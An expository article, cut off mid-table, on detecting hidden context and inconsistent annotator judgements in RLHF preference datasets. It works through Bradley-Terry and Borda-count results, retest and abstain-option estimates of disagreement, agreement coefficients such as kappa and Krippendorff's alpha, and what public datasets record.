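# Detecting Inconsistent Human Feedback in Preference Datasets

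## How unrecorded influences distort preference labels

A preference dataset records human judgements about AI responses. Each entry contains a comparison (one prompt with two candidate responses) and a preference label, which records the choice of the person who judged them (the annotator). Developers use these datasets to train chatbots for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Annotators often contradict one another, and sometimes themselves. Some contradictions come from carelessness, and others from influences that the dataset doesn't record, such as who was judging, by what criterion and in what frame of mind. This unrecorded information is called hidden context. An audit estimates how much hidden context affected a dataset's labels, and where.

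### From preference labels to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which are also areas where one would expect people to differ.

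Preference labels record less than the judgements behind them. In Anthropic's early work, annotators graded each pair on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not record a tie, and the developers then reduced the grade to a binary choice for training. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct such decisions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

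To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Fitting still produces scores when no set of scores can reproduce the real choice frequencies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover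 from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the result is the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to those frequencies, with the most weight on the pairs that occur most often. This approximation can be poor even when nothing fails during training.

The last step of RLHF can magnify errors in the scores. Training normally penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of training under this penalty, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. Here $r$ is the response's score, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. When $\beta$ is large, even a small difference in scores shifts a lot of probability.

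### Hidden context and where it comes from

Under the Bradley-Terry model all annotators work from the same scores, and any disagreement is random error around them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, dropped that assumption. They define hidden context as any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation a response $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$, where $z$ stands for everything the reward model does not receive. The annotator chooses with $z$ in place, picking whichever response has the higher utility at that moment. The dataset then shows only how often $a$ beats $b$ once all the different values of $z$ are pooled:

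$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big]$$

Here $O$ is 1 if $u(a,z)$ is greater than $u(b,z)$, 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. The average is taken over choices. Because $O$ depends only on how the two values compare, it discards the size of each annotator's gain or loss before averaging.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and 80% of the customers have high incomes. The example doesn't quantify the effects, so suppose that a high-income student loses 1 unit from the clutter and a low-income student gains 10. Showing the information then has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. A Bradley-Terry fit to an 80–20 split scores the grant response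 1.39 points below the alternative. Training then divides the odds of the grant response by 4 with $\beta$ = 1 and by 64 with $\beta$ = 3.

Every student in that dataset labeled honestly and judged correctly for themselves. An auditor who mistook the 20% for noise and removed it would make the chatbot worse. The labels also don't record how much each student gains or loses. With these numbers, the average turns positive once the low-income students gain more than 4 units, but the labels split 80–20 whether those students gain 1 unit, 10 or 1,000.

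Differences between people, such as income, are the most familiar of the four sources of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. Whenever a developer pools labels from many annotators, the annotator's identity is part of the hidden context $z$.

An annotator's circumstances can also distort preference labels. Preferences might change with the day of the week or the month, and the reward model receives no date. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, adds fatigue over a long session, mood, and the examples the annotator has just seen. It cites doctors, whose prescribing shifts systematically as they tire through the day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats a shift in the annotator's state as an alternative explanation of preference labels. This is still a hypothesis with proposed signatures to look for, so an auditor should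 not assume an effect of any particular size.

Datasets can also mix objectives. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. If the two parts are combined without their instructions, a refusal to answer a dangerous request can be preferred under one criterion and rejected under the other, and nothing in the text explains why. Even within one part, annotators may pursue different objectives because they interpret the same instructions differently.

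The remaining source is error and irrationality. A simple version gives each response a fixed utility and adds fresh random noise at each judgement, so $z$ is the noise. Some errors do not fit this description. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including a bias toward long answers. If all annotators share that bias, it is not hidden context, because length is visible in the text. The reward model then learns to reward length, and a search for hidden context will miss the bias because it causes no disagreement among annotators.

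### What the reward model learns instead

With only two responses to rank, as in the grant example, the reward model sides with the majority. With more than two, the outcome is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the others:

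$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and each response counts as an even match against itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model free to give each response any score.

The proof turns on one property of the best fit. Take a response $a$ and nudge its score up or down. At the best fit a tiny nudge leaves the training loss unchanged, and (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores that the full proof also covers) this happens only when

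$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the win chances that the fitted scores predict for $a$. The right side adds up the win rates in the labels, which is the Borda count times $n$. Every response is compared with the same set of responses, so a response's predicted total rises exactly when its score rises. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity through Bradley and Terry's work back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues explained what it means for RLHF with hidden context.

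Borda count can contradict average utility even when every majority gets the answer right. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats B in 60% of labels, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. A is worth 0 in every context where B is worth only 1. In each pair, the majority picks the response with the higher average utility. The reward model still ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Fitting the model to these three win rates gives B a reward of about 1.17, A about 1.03 and C zero. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, compared with 60% in the labels.

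Many developers replace the labels on each comparison with the majority choice before training, which would reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step turns the aggregation into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. An auditor needs to know whether this step took place, since it also erases the record of how split the annotators were.

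The choice of which responses to sample can also change the ranking a model learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extended the Borda result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, two equally common types of annotator disagree about two responses, and a third response appears rarely. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. This effect persists even with infinitely many labels.

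A developer might well want a rule like Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. But it can also favour bland responses. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly wants long summaries, another that strongly wants short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium length. Medium wins under Borda count, although it has the lowest average utility of the three. However, maximising average utility can amount to serving whichever minority has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues concede could be quite dangerous. The objection that remains is that most developers never chose Borda count and only adopted it through their loss function. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because someone who wants A to finish above B can help by also marking B below C, whatever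 they think of C.

The learned ranking still matches the order of average utility if the effects of hidden context on utility are random, independent across responses, and drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions. The grant example falls far short of them, because income matters enormously for one response and hardly at all for the other. Auditors should therefore worry less about the total amount of disagreement than about disagreement concentrated on particular kinds of response.

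Real reward models also depart from the theorem's assumptions. One network scores all responses to all prompts, so changing one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in a simple class of such models, the fitted scores can reverse a comparison on which every annotator agrees. According to the Stanford chapter, collection pipelines may also oversample long or controversial responses, which changes the implicit voting rule. Borda count is therefore best taken as a description of how the method tends to behave, since it will not predict every score.

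### Why comparisons alone cannot recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always identify the response with the higher average value from preference labels alone. Their proof needs only two responses. Let response $a$ be worth 0 to everyone. In one case, $b$ is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1 and it is better than $a$. In another case, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1 and it is worse than $a$. The labels split exactly 50–50 in both cases. An algorithm that receives only the labels, however many there are, must rank the responses the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

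This proof assumes that annotators always pick the response they value more. Realistic noise in their choices reveals some information about how strongly they prefer it, but not enough to avoid the impossibility. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of noisy choice with at least two types of annotator, provided that the data do not show which annotator gave which label.

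The remedy is to record more information about each choice. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times can be used to recover the average preference, under a model in which people decide faster when they care more. Standard preference datasets do not yet include response times.

### Why detection comes first, and the order of an audit

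Hidden context can reverse a ranking, and no processing of the comparisons alone will reliably correct it. The remedies are better instructions, extra fields, separate models for separate groups, or another source of training signal. All of them cost money, and a dataset whose disagreement comes mostly from inattention may need none. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore say the first step is to detect how far hidden context affects the dataset as a whole and each item in it. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detection as the main use of their method. A warning sign is a reason for developers to go back to the data, look more carefully, and try to represent more of the missing context.

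An audit built on this idea has six steps, and the early ones limit what the later ones can show.

1. Check what the dataset records. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that forced choices with no annotator identities cannot reveal whether a split reflects lasting differences, chance or concealed ties.
2. Measure disagreement, both between annotators and between one annotator's answers to the same item on different occasions.
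3. Model it. Distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to output a range of scores for each response, estimates how much of the variation the visible text leaves unexplained.
4. Locate the individual comparisons that hidden context affects most.
5. Explain it, by working out what the missing $z$ is. Two criteria under one label call for a different repair from two groups of people with different needs.
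6. Act on the result: change the instructions or the collection, model the groups separately, or stop using preference labels for that part of the model's behaviour.

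## Checking what the dataset can reveal

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same comparison and split 50–50. Perhaps nobody had a settled view, and chance decided each answer. Perhaps half firmly preferred one response and half the other, and each annotator would give the same answer again tomorrow. Or perhaps all 100 thought the responses equally good and picked one only because they had to. A developer should respond differently in each case, but the labels look the same in all three. Telling the cases apart takes information that many datasets lack, so an audit begins by checking which fields the dataset contains, before analyzing its labels.

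### Three quantities behind a split

Saravanan and colleagues model how annotators would answer if they could decline to choose. A preference for the first response counts as +1, for the second as −1, and anything else (a tie, an abstention, a refusal or "cannot compare") as 0. Each annotator also has a stable type, which covers whatever persists about that person, such as values, taste or how they interpret the instructions.

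Imagine putting one comparison to one annotator many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Call the average answer $m$ and the share of zeros $a$. An annotator who would choose the first response 70% of the time, the second 10% and neither 20% has $m$ = 0.6 and $a$ = 0.2. Averaging over all annotators gives three numbers for the comparison:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$$

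Here $\mu$ is the average preference, $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement and $\alpha$ is the non-binary share. Persistent disagreement is 0 when all annotators have the same tendency, no matter how much their individual answers vary. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the annotators always choose one response and half always choose the other.

In most datasets, annotators must choose one of the two responses. Under the model, an annotator with no preference flips a fair coin. Coin flips favour neither response, so the average label stays at $\mu$, and the share of labels for the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$. A 70–30 split therefore means $\mu = 0.4$.

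### What anonymous binary data leave open

With anonymous binary data, $\mu$ is all that anyone can learn about a comparison. Saravanan and colleagues proved that every combination of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ within these limits produces exactly the same labels:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha+\tau \le 1-\mu^2$$

Neither quantity can be negative. For a 70–30 split, the non-binary share could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

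Both limits hold because an annotator who has no preference a share $a$ of the time cannot average more than $1-a$ in either direction, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging this over annotators gives the limit on $\alpha$. Because $m$ lies between −1 and 1, we also have $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$, and averaging again gives $\mathbb{E}[m^2] \le 1-\alpha$. The second limit follows because $\tau = \mathbb{E}[m^2] - \mu^2$.

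The proof also has to show that every combination inside the limits can occur. If all annotators are alike, $\tau$ is 0. If each annotator either always picks the first response, always picks the second, or never has a preference, $\tau$ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions produces every value in between.

At $\mu$ = 0, the three explanations of a 50–50 split look like this:

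| | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two annotators disagree | An annotator contradicts their own first answer | Annotators abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An unsure annotator prefers one response each time they are asked, though not always the same one, while an indifferent annotator never prefers either. Anonymous binary data contain only the information in the fourth column, which is the same in every row.

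Collecting more of the same labels does not help distinguish two camps from a case where everyone is unsure. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that gives a result of "two camps" 90% of the time when there really are two camps will also give that result 90% of the time when everyone is unsure. Pukdee and colleagues describe the same limit more generally, noting that comparisons encode only the probability that one response beats another, whatever process generated them.

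The limits are still useful when a split is lopsided. At 95–5, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.1 and $\tau$ at most 0.19, so an auditor can focus on other comparisons. But the auditor needs enough labels on that comparison to know the split is 95–5. If a dataset has only one label per comparison, even $\mu$ is unknown for each one.

### How retests identify persistent disagreement

Retests provide the missing evidence about $\tau$. The derivation uses answers coded as ±1, so the product of two answers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The probability that they differ is therefore half the difference between 1 and the average product.

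Take two different annotators first. Their answers are independent and each averages $\mu$, so the product averages $\mu^2$:

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}$$

Now take two answers from one annotator. Both have the same average $m$, so the product averages $m^2$ for that annotator, and $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$ over all annotators:

$$D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half the variance of $m$:

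$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mu^2}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two annotators disagree 40% of the time, and annotators contradict their own earlier answer 15% of the time. The difference is 25 percentage points, so $\tau$ = 0.5. For a single comparison, 40% disagreement corresponds to a split of about 72–28, where $\tau$ could be at most 0.8. Stable differences between annotators account for 25 of the 40 points of disagreement. The other 15 would remain even if all annotators shared the same tendencies.

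The 15% self-disagreement rate also limits the non-binary share, $\alpha$. An annotator with no preference who must choose twice will contradict themselves half the time, so $\alpha$ is at most twice 15%, or 30%. Retests cannot narrow this range further, because unsure and indifferent annotators contradict themselves equally often.

If half of the annotators misread the instructions in the same way every time, $\tau$ rises just as much as it would if they held different values, so a high $\tau$ does not show that their values differ. Hidden context can also be present when $\tau$ is low. Mood, fatigue and the previous example can change one person's answer between occasions, and the model treats these changes as inconsistency.

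### How an abstain option identifies the non-binary share

Adding an abstain option lets an auditor measure $\alpha$ directly, as the share of annotators who abstain. The average preference $\mu$ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second. If 45% choose the first, 25% choose the second and 30% abstain, $\mu$ = 0.2 and $\alpha$ = 0.3. A forced choice would have turned these judgements into a 60–40 split.

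Persistent disagreement in this example could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.66. The abstain option provides no information about $\tau$, and ordinary retests provide only an upper bound on $\alpha$, so an auditor who wants to estimate both needs data from the abstain option and from retests.

A single abstain button also merges different judgements. "These are equally good" means that either response will do, while "I cannot compare these" may mean that the annotator lacks the expertise or that the instructions are unclear about which quality matters more. Saravanan and colleagues show that one button identifies only the total across these judgements, whereas separate buttons identify how much each contributes.

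Retests that include the abstain option also show whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether those people lean towards one response when they do choose. If so, a developer who deletes abstentions will underrepresent one side of the disagreement.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The $\tau/2$ formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent once the annotator's type is fixed, which fails when annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose annotators would contradict themselves 30% of the time if they judged afresh, but they repeat a remembered answer on half of the retests. The observed self-contradiction rate is then 15%. With 40% disagreement between annotators, the true $\tau$ is 0.2 but the estimate is 0.5, so the result in the worked example above could be mostly a memory effect.

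Changes of mind, by contrast, lower the estimate. With two equally large and completely firm camps, $\tau$ is 1. But if a tenth of each camp changes sides before the retest, self-disagreement is 10% and the estimate drops to 0.8.

Lengthening the gap between tests reduces one of these errors but increases the other. After a short gap, annotators still remember their first answers, and a mood that lasts all afternoon is counted as part of an annotator's stable type. After a long gap, they remember less, but their views have had more time to change. No choice of gap removes both errors, so an estimate of $\tau$ means little unless it is reported with the length of the gap.

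The order of the responses matters too. Some indifferent annotators may always click the left-hand response, while others always click the right. If the order never changes, they look like two groups with stable, opposing preferences. Always swapping the order at the retest overcorrects, because all of these annotators then contradict themselves. Drawing the order at random each time makes their clicks behave like the coin flips in the model.

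Without random ordering, even the estimate of $\mu$ can be wrong. If a fraction $\alpha$ of annotators are undecided and pick the first response with probability $\lambda$, the average label becomes $\mu + (2\lambda-1)\alpha$. For example, if 40% of annotators are undecided and always pick the first response, while the other 60% are evenly divided, the labels split 70–30 even though neither response has more supporters.

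A simple check is whether annotators choose one position too often. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that annotators in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, chose the response labeled B 1.78 times as often as the other response. That alone does not prove a position bias, since stronger models may have supplied more of the B responses. Random ordering does not stop undecided annotators from defaulting to the longer answer, because a response has the same length in either position.

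Finally, an auditor has to measure both disagreement rates on the same comparisons and with the same mix of annotators. If the auditor retests only the difficult comparisons but measures disagreement between annotators on the whole dataset, self-disagreement will look too high and $\tau$ too low.

### How many retests an estimate needs

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough to decide, for every comparison in a set, whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie above or below chosen cut-offs. The required number of retest pairs for each comparison is

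$$n \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

where $Q$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of any mistake, and the margin $\Gamma$ is the smallest distance between a true value and its cut-off. For one comparison, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 3,200 × ln 120, or about 15,300 retest pairs. The guarantee also calls for about 61,000 ordinary labels and 960 labels with an abstain option.

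These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. In the worked example, a standard normal approximation suggests that about 800 retests would estimate $\tau$ to within 0.05, the accuracy the guarantee relies on, if $\mu$ is well known. That is still far too many to collect for a single comparison, and with 32 retests the standard error would be about 0.13.

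An auditor can average over many comparisons without knowing $\mu$ for each one. Because $\tau$ is twice the difference between two disagreement rates, the average $\tau$ is twice the difference between the average rates. Suppose an auditor collects labels from two annotators and one retest for each of 2,000 comparisons. If the disagreement rates are 40% between annotators and 15% on retest, the 95% interval for the average $\tau$ is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. With 500 comparisons, the interval is about twice as wide. Both intervals widen if a few people supply most of the retests.

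Counting disagreements between pairs of annotators is safer than estimating $\mu$ for each comparison and squaring it. Squaring a noisy estimate of $\mu$ overestimates $\mu^2$ on average, which lowers the estimate of $\tau$ by an average of $(1-\mu^2)/n$ with $n$ labels. With four labels on an evenly split comparison, this average error is 0.25.

An average can hide a concentrated problem. An average $\tau$ of 0.1 might mean small differences everywhere, or two groups with firm, opposing preferences on a tenth of the comparisons. The auditor should therefore divide the dataset into strata, such as refusals, medical questions or creative writing, and collect enough retests for each. Choosing the strata before looking at the results avoids singling out whichever stratum happened to score highest.

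Saravanan and colleagues ran only synthetic experiments. In one, they simulated 360 comparisons in three groups that had the same splits but different values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule based on labels alone did no better than chance at identifying the groups, while a rule that also used retests and abstentions identified them reliably. This confirms the algebra under the model's assumptions, but a simulation cannot show how much real annotators remember or whether they use an abstain button as intended.

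### What three-way choices and annotator identities add

Another way to get more from each annotator is to offer a third response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers annotators who score responses on features such as relevance and style, each with their own weights. If half of the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every possible comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. One binary choice per annotator therefore cannot reveal how weights vary across the population, even with infinitely many annotators. The paper uses an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that asking each annotator to pick a favourite among three responses can reveal this, under mild conditions that include enough variety in the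 responses.

Three-way choices can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of the annotators strongly prefer longer responses and half strongly prefer shorter ones. Every pairwise comparison between short, medium and long responses then splits 50–50, exactly as it would if nobody cared about length. But when annotators choose among all three, with a score gap of 3 between neighbouring lengths, they pick the medium response about 5% of the time, compared with a third of the time if nobody cares about length.

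Retests are still necessary. If every annotator wanted long responses on some days and short ones on others, the medium response would do just as badly. Chidambaram and colleagues can recover lasting differences because they assume that the randomness in each person's choices has a particular logistic form, an assumption the retest formula does not need.

Knowing which labels came from the same annotator helps even when nobody answered the same comparison twice. Suppose two comparisons each offer a long response and a short one, and annotators split 50–50 on both. If 75% of annotators choose the same length both times, their answers have a covariance of 0.5. A covariance cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two variances, so $\tau$ must average at least 0.5 over the two comparisons. The labels should come from different sessions, since a passing mood could otherwise produce the same pattern.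 A covariance near zero is inconclusive, because annotators may divide differently on different questions.

Knowing which labels came from the same user also helps with training. Shirali and colleagues showed that anonymous labels cannot reveal the average reward across types of user, but that pairing each label with another from the same user is enough for a first-order correction. This brings training closer to the average but does not make it exact. They also found a loss function that reaches the right answer without a separate reward model if every type of user labels every comparison. However, it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree, and they proved that no such loss can use the rest. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models for different users, which takes more computation.

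### What public datasets record

Few public datasets contain enough information for these tests. Jha considered four datasets for comparing the judgements of crowdworkers and experts, and two were unusable. MultiPref was suitable because two crowdworkers and two experts labeled every comparison, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Each PRISM conversation has a single participant, so the dataset can't be used to measure disagreement on a given comparison. It does record who the participants are, which makes it useful for studying patterns in one person's choices.

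HelpSteer2, the other unusable dataset, needs more care because its contents have changed. Jha describes it as aggregated scores for each response, with no annotator identities and no pairwise preferences. That matches the first release, in 2024. Its developer, Nvidia, later added pairwise preferences and individual annotations, which let an auditor measure disagreement between annotators. An auditor should establish which files a model's developer actually used, and whether the individual annotations have identifiers that link one person's answers across items.

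In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 annotators to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded each annotator's demographic and psychological traits. Such complete overlap is rare and lets an auditor examine both disagreement on each prompt and patterns across prompts. The ratings concern prompts, though, so they don't directly measure which of two responses people prefer. Li and colleagues also inserted three attention checks, which told annotators to give a rating within a stated range, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. These checks can't replace retests, because someone can follow every instruction and still rate a borderline prompt differently the next day.

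None of the five datasets below includes planned retests, so an auditor who wants to estimate $\tau$ has to collect them. If the original annotators are unavailable, new ones can judge a sample of the old comparisons. Their answers describe the original labels only to the extent that the new annotators resemble the old ones and work from the same instructions.

| Dataset | What it records | What an auditor can test | What it cannot show |
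|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One chosen and one rejected response per comparison, in separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts; no annotator identities | Whether the two criteria conflict; model-based estimates of hidden context | Disagreement between annotators, $\tau$, $\alpha$ |
| MultiPref | Two crowd and two expert labels per comparison, with ties | Disagreement within and between the two groups; the share of ties | $\tau$; how often annotators could not compare the responses |
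| HelpSteer2, first release | Aggregated scores for each response | Model-based estimates, after converting scores to comparisons | Disagreement between annotators, $\tau$, $\alpha$ |
| HelpSteer2, later additions | Pairwise preferences and individual annotations | Disagreement between annotators | $\tau$ |
| PRISM | One identified participant per conversation, with survey answers | Patterns across one person's choices; links with personal traits | Disagreement on the same item, $\tau$, $\alpha$ |
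| PluriHarms | Harm ratings of 150 prompts by the same 100 annotators, with their traits | Disagreement on each prompt; patterns across prompts; links with traits | Preferences between responses, $\tau$, $\alpha$ |

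## Measuring disagreement between annotators

When a dataset has at least two labels per comparison, as MultiPref and the fuller HelpSteer2 files do, an auditor can measure how often annotators contradict one another. This rate is one of the two disagreement rates needed to estimate $\tau$. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding how to treat ties, split votes and easy comparisons is harder, and those decisions can change the result a great deal.

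### From labels to an agreement coefficient

The auditor needs the individual labels, not majority votes. Each label should identify the response the annotator preferred, not its position on the screen, because annotators may have seen the two responses in different orders. Raw agreement on a comparison is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. Four annotators make six pairs, so if three prefer one response and the fourth prefers the other, three of the six pairs agree and raw agreement is 50%. Raw agreement for the dataset is the average over its comparisons.

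Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone, because people sometimes agree by luck, and more often when they have fewer options. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 comparisons and can declare a tie:

| | Second annotator: A better | Tie | B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A better | 28 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| Tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| B better | 6 | 6 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

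They agree on 28 + 8 + 28 = 64 comparisons. If both used each label as often as they do here but answered at random, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the annotators covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1-A_e} = \frac{0.64-0.36}{1-0.36} \approx 0.44$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. If the annotators had no tie option and chose A and B equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 64% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.28.

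Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which one of two labels accounts for 95% of the data. Annotators who answered at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is worse than chance. A preference dataset can become this lopsided if response A always comes from a much stronger model. Swapping the names A and B in a random half of the comparisons brings chance agreement back to 50% and raises kappa, even though the annotators' judgments are the same. Kappa then measures whether annotators agree about the winner, whereas before the swap it measured whether they agreed about when the weaker model wins.

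The choice of coefficient matters just as much for rare labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. The paper reports a kappa of 0.411 for this question and 0.846 for Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how common each label is. Both values correspond to raw agreement of about 88%. An audit should report raw agreement alongside any coefficient.

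Ordinary kappa treats a tie against a win as just as serious as two opposite winners. Quadratic weighting corrects this by multiplying each disagreement by its squared distance on the scale. In the table, one annotator chose a tie and the other a winner in 24 comparisons (distance 1), and the two chose opposite winners in 12 (distance 2), for a total of 24 × 1 + 12 × 4 = 72. Random answers would give 32 × 1 + 32 × 4 = 160, so weighted kappa is 1 − 72/160 = 0.55. On a five-point scale, opposite extremes count 16 times as much as neighbouring answers, so a few extreme disagreements can lower kappa sharply.

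Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement in a similar way:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The subscript distinguishes it from the non-binary share $\alpha$. To estimate chance disagreement $D_e$, alpha pools the labels of all annotators, so it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It also accepts different distance measures; for the table it gives 0.44, or 0.55 with squared distances. Alpha suits crowdsourced data better than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the labeling habits of two particular people. In a crowdsourced file, the "first annotator" column may contain labels from hundreds of people.

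An auditor should also check which labels were used to calculate alpha. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators agreed with one another on 56% of judgements, with an alpha of 0.47. The calculation coded each judgement as a tie or as the name of the preferred model, which gives seven possible labels for six models. An alpha of 0.47 with 56% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 17%. But each comparison offers only three options, and with three labels chance agreement cannot be below 33%. Coding the same judgements as "first", "second" or "tie" would therefore give an alpha of at most 0.34. In 63% of the conflicting pairs, one annotator chose a tie and the other chose a model.

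### What a low value leaves open

Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysts, who commonly treat values of at least 0.8 as reliable and discard data below 0.667. Those cut-offs suit tasks in which all annotators should reach the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, cautions that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity or different interpretations as well as poor data.

An agreement coefficient cannot replace retests because it does not separate noise from firm differences between annotators. With forced choices and shuffled names, kappa equals $2A_o-1$, which is the average of $\mu^2$ over the dataset. This average does not show how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. A kappa of 0.25 could mean that every comparison splits 75–25, or that a quarter are unanimous and the rest split 50–50.

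High agreement does not prove quality. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. A high figure may also measure the reliability of averaged grades rather than agreement between individuals. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grades and a reliability of 0.802 for a panel's average grade. Averaging cancels individual differences, including those an audit of hidden context is meant to find.

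### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a comparison as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, four annotators per comparison stated how strongly they preferred one response. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the paper used the difference between ratings, treating 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as significant.

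| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
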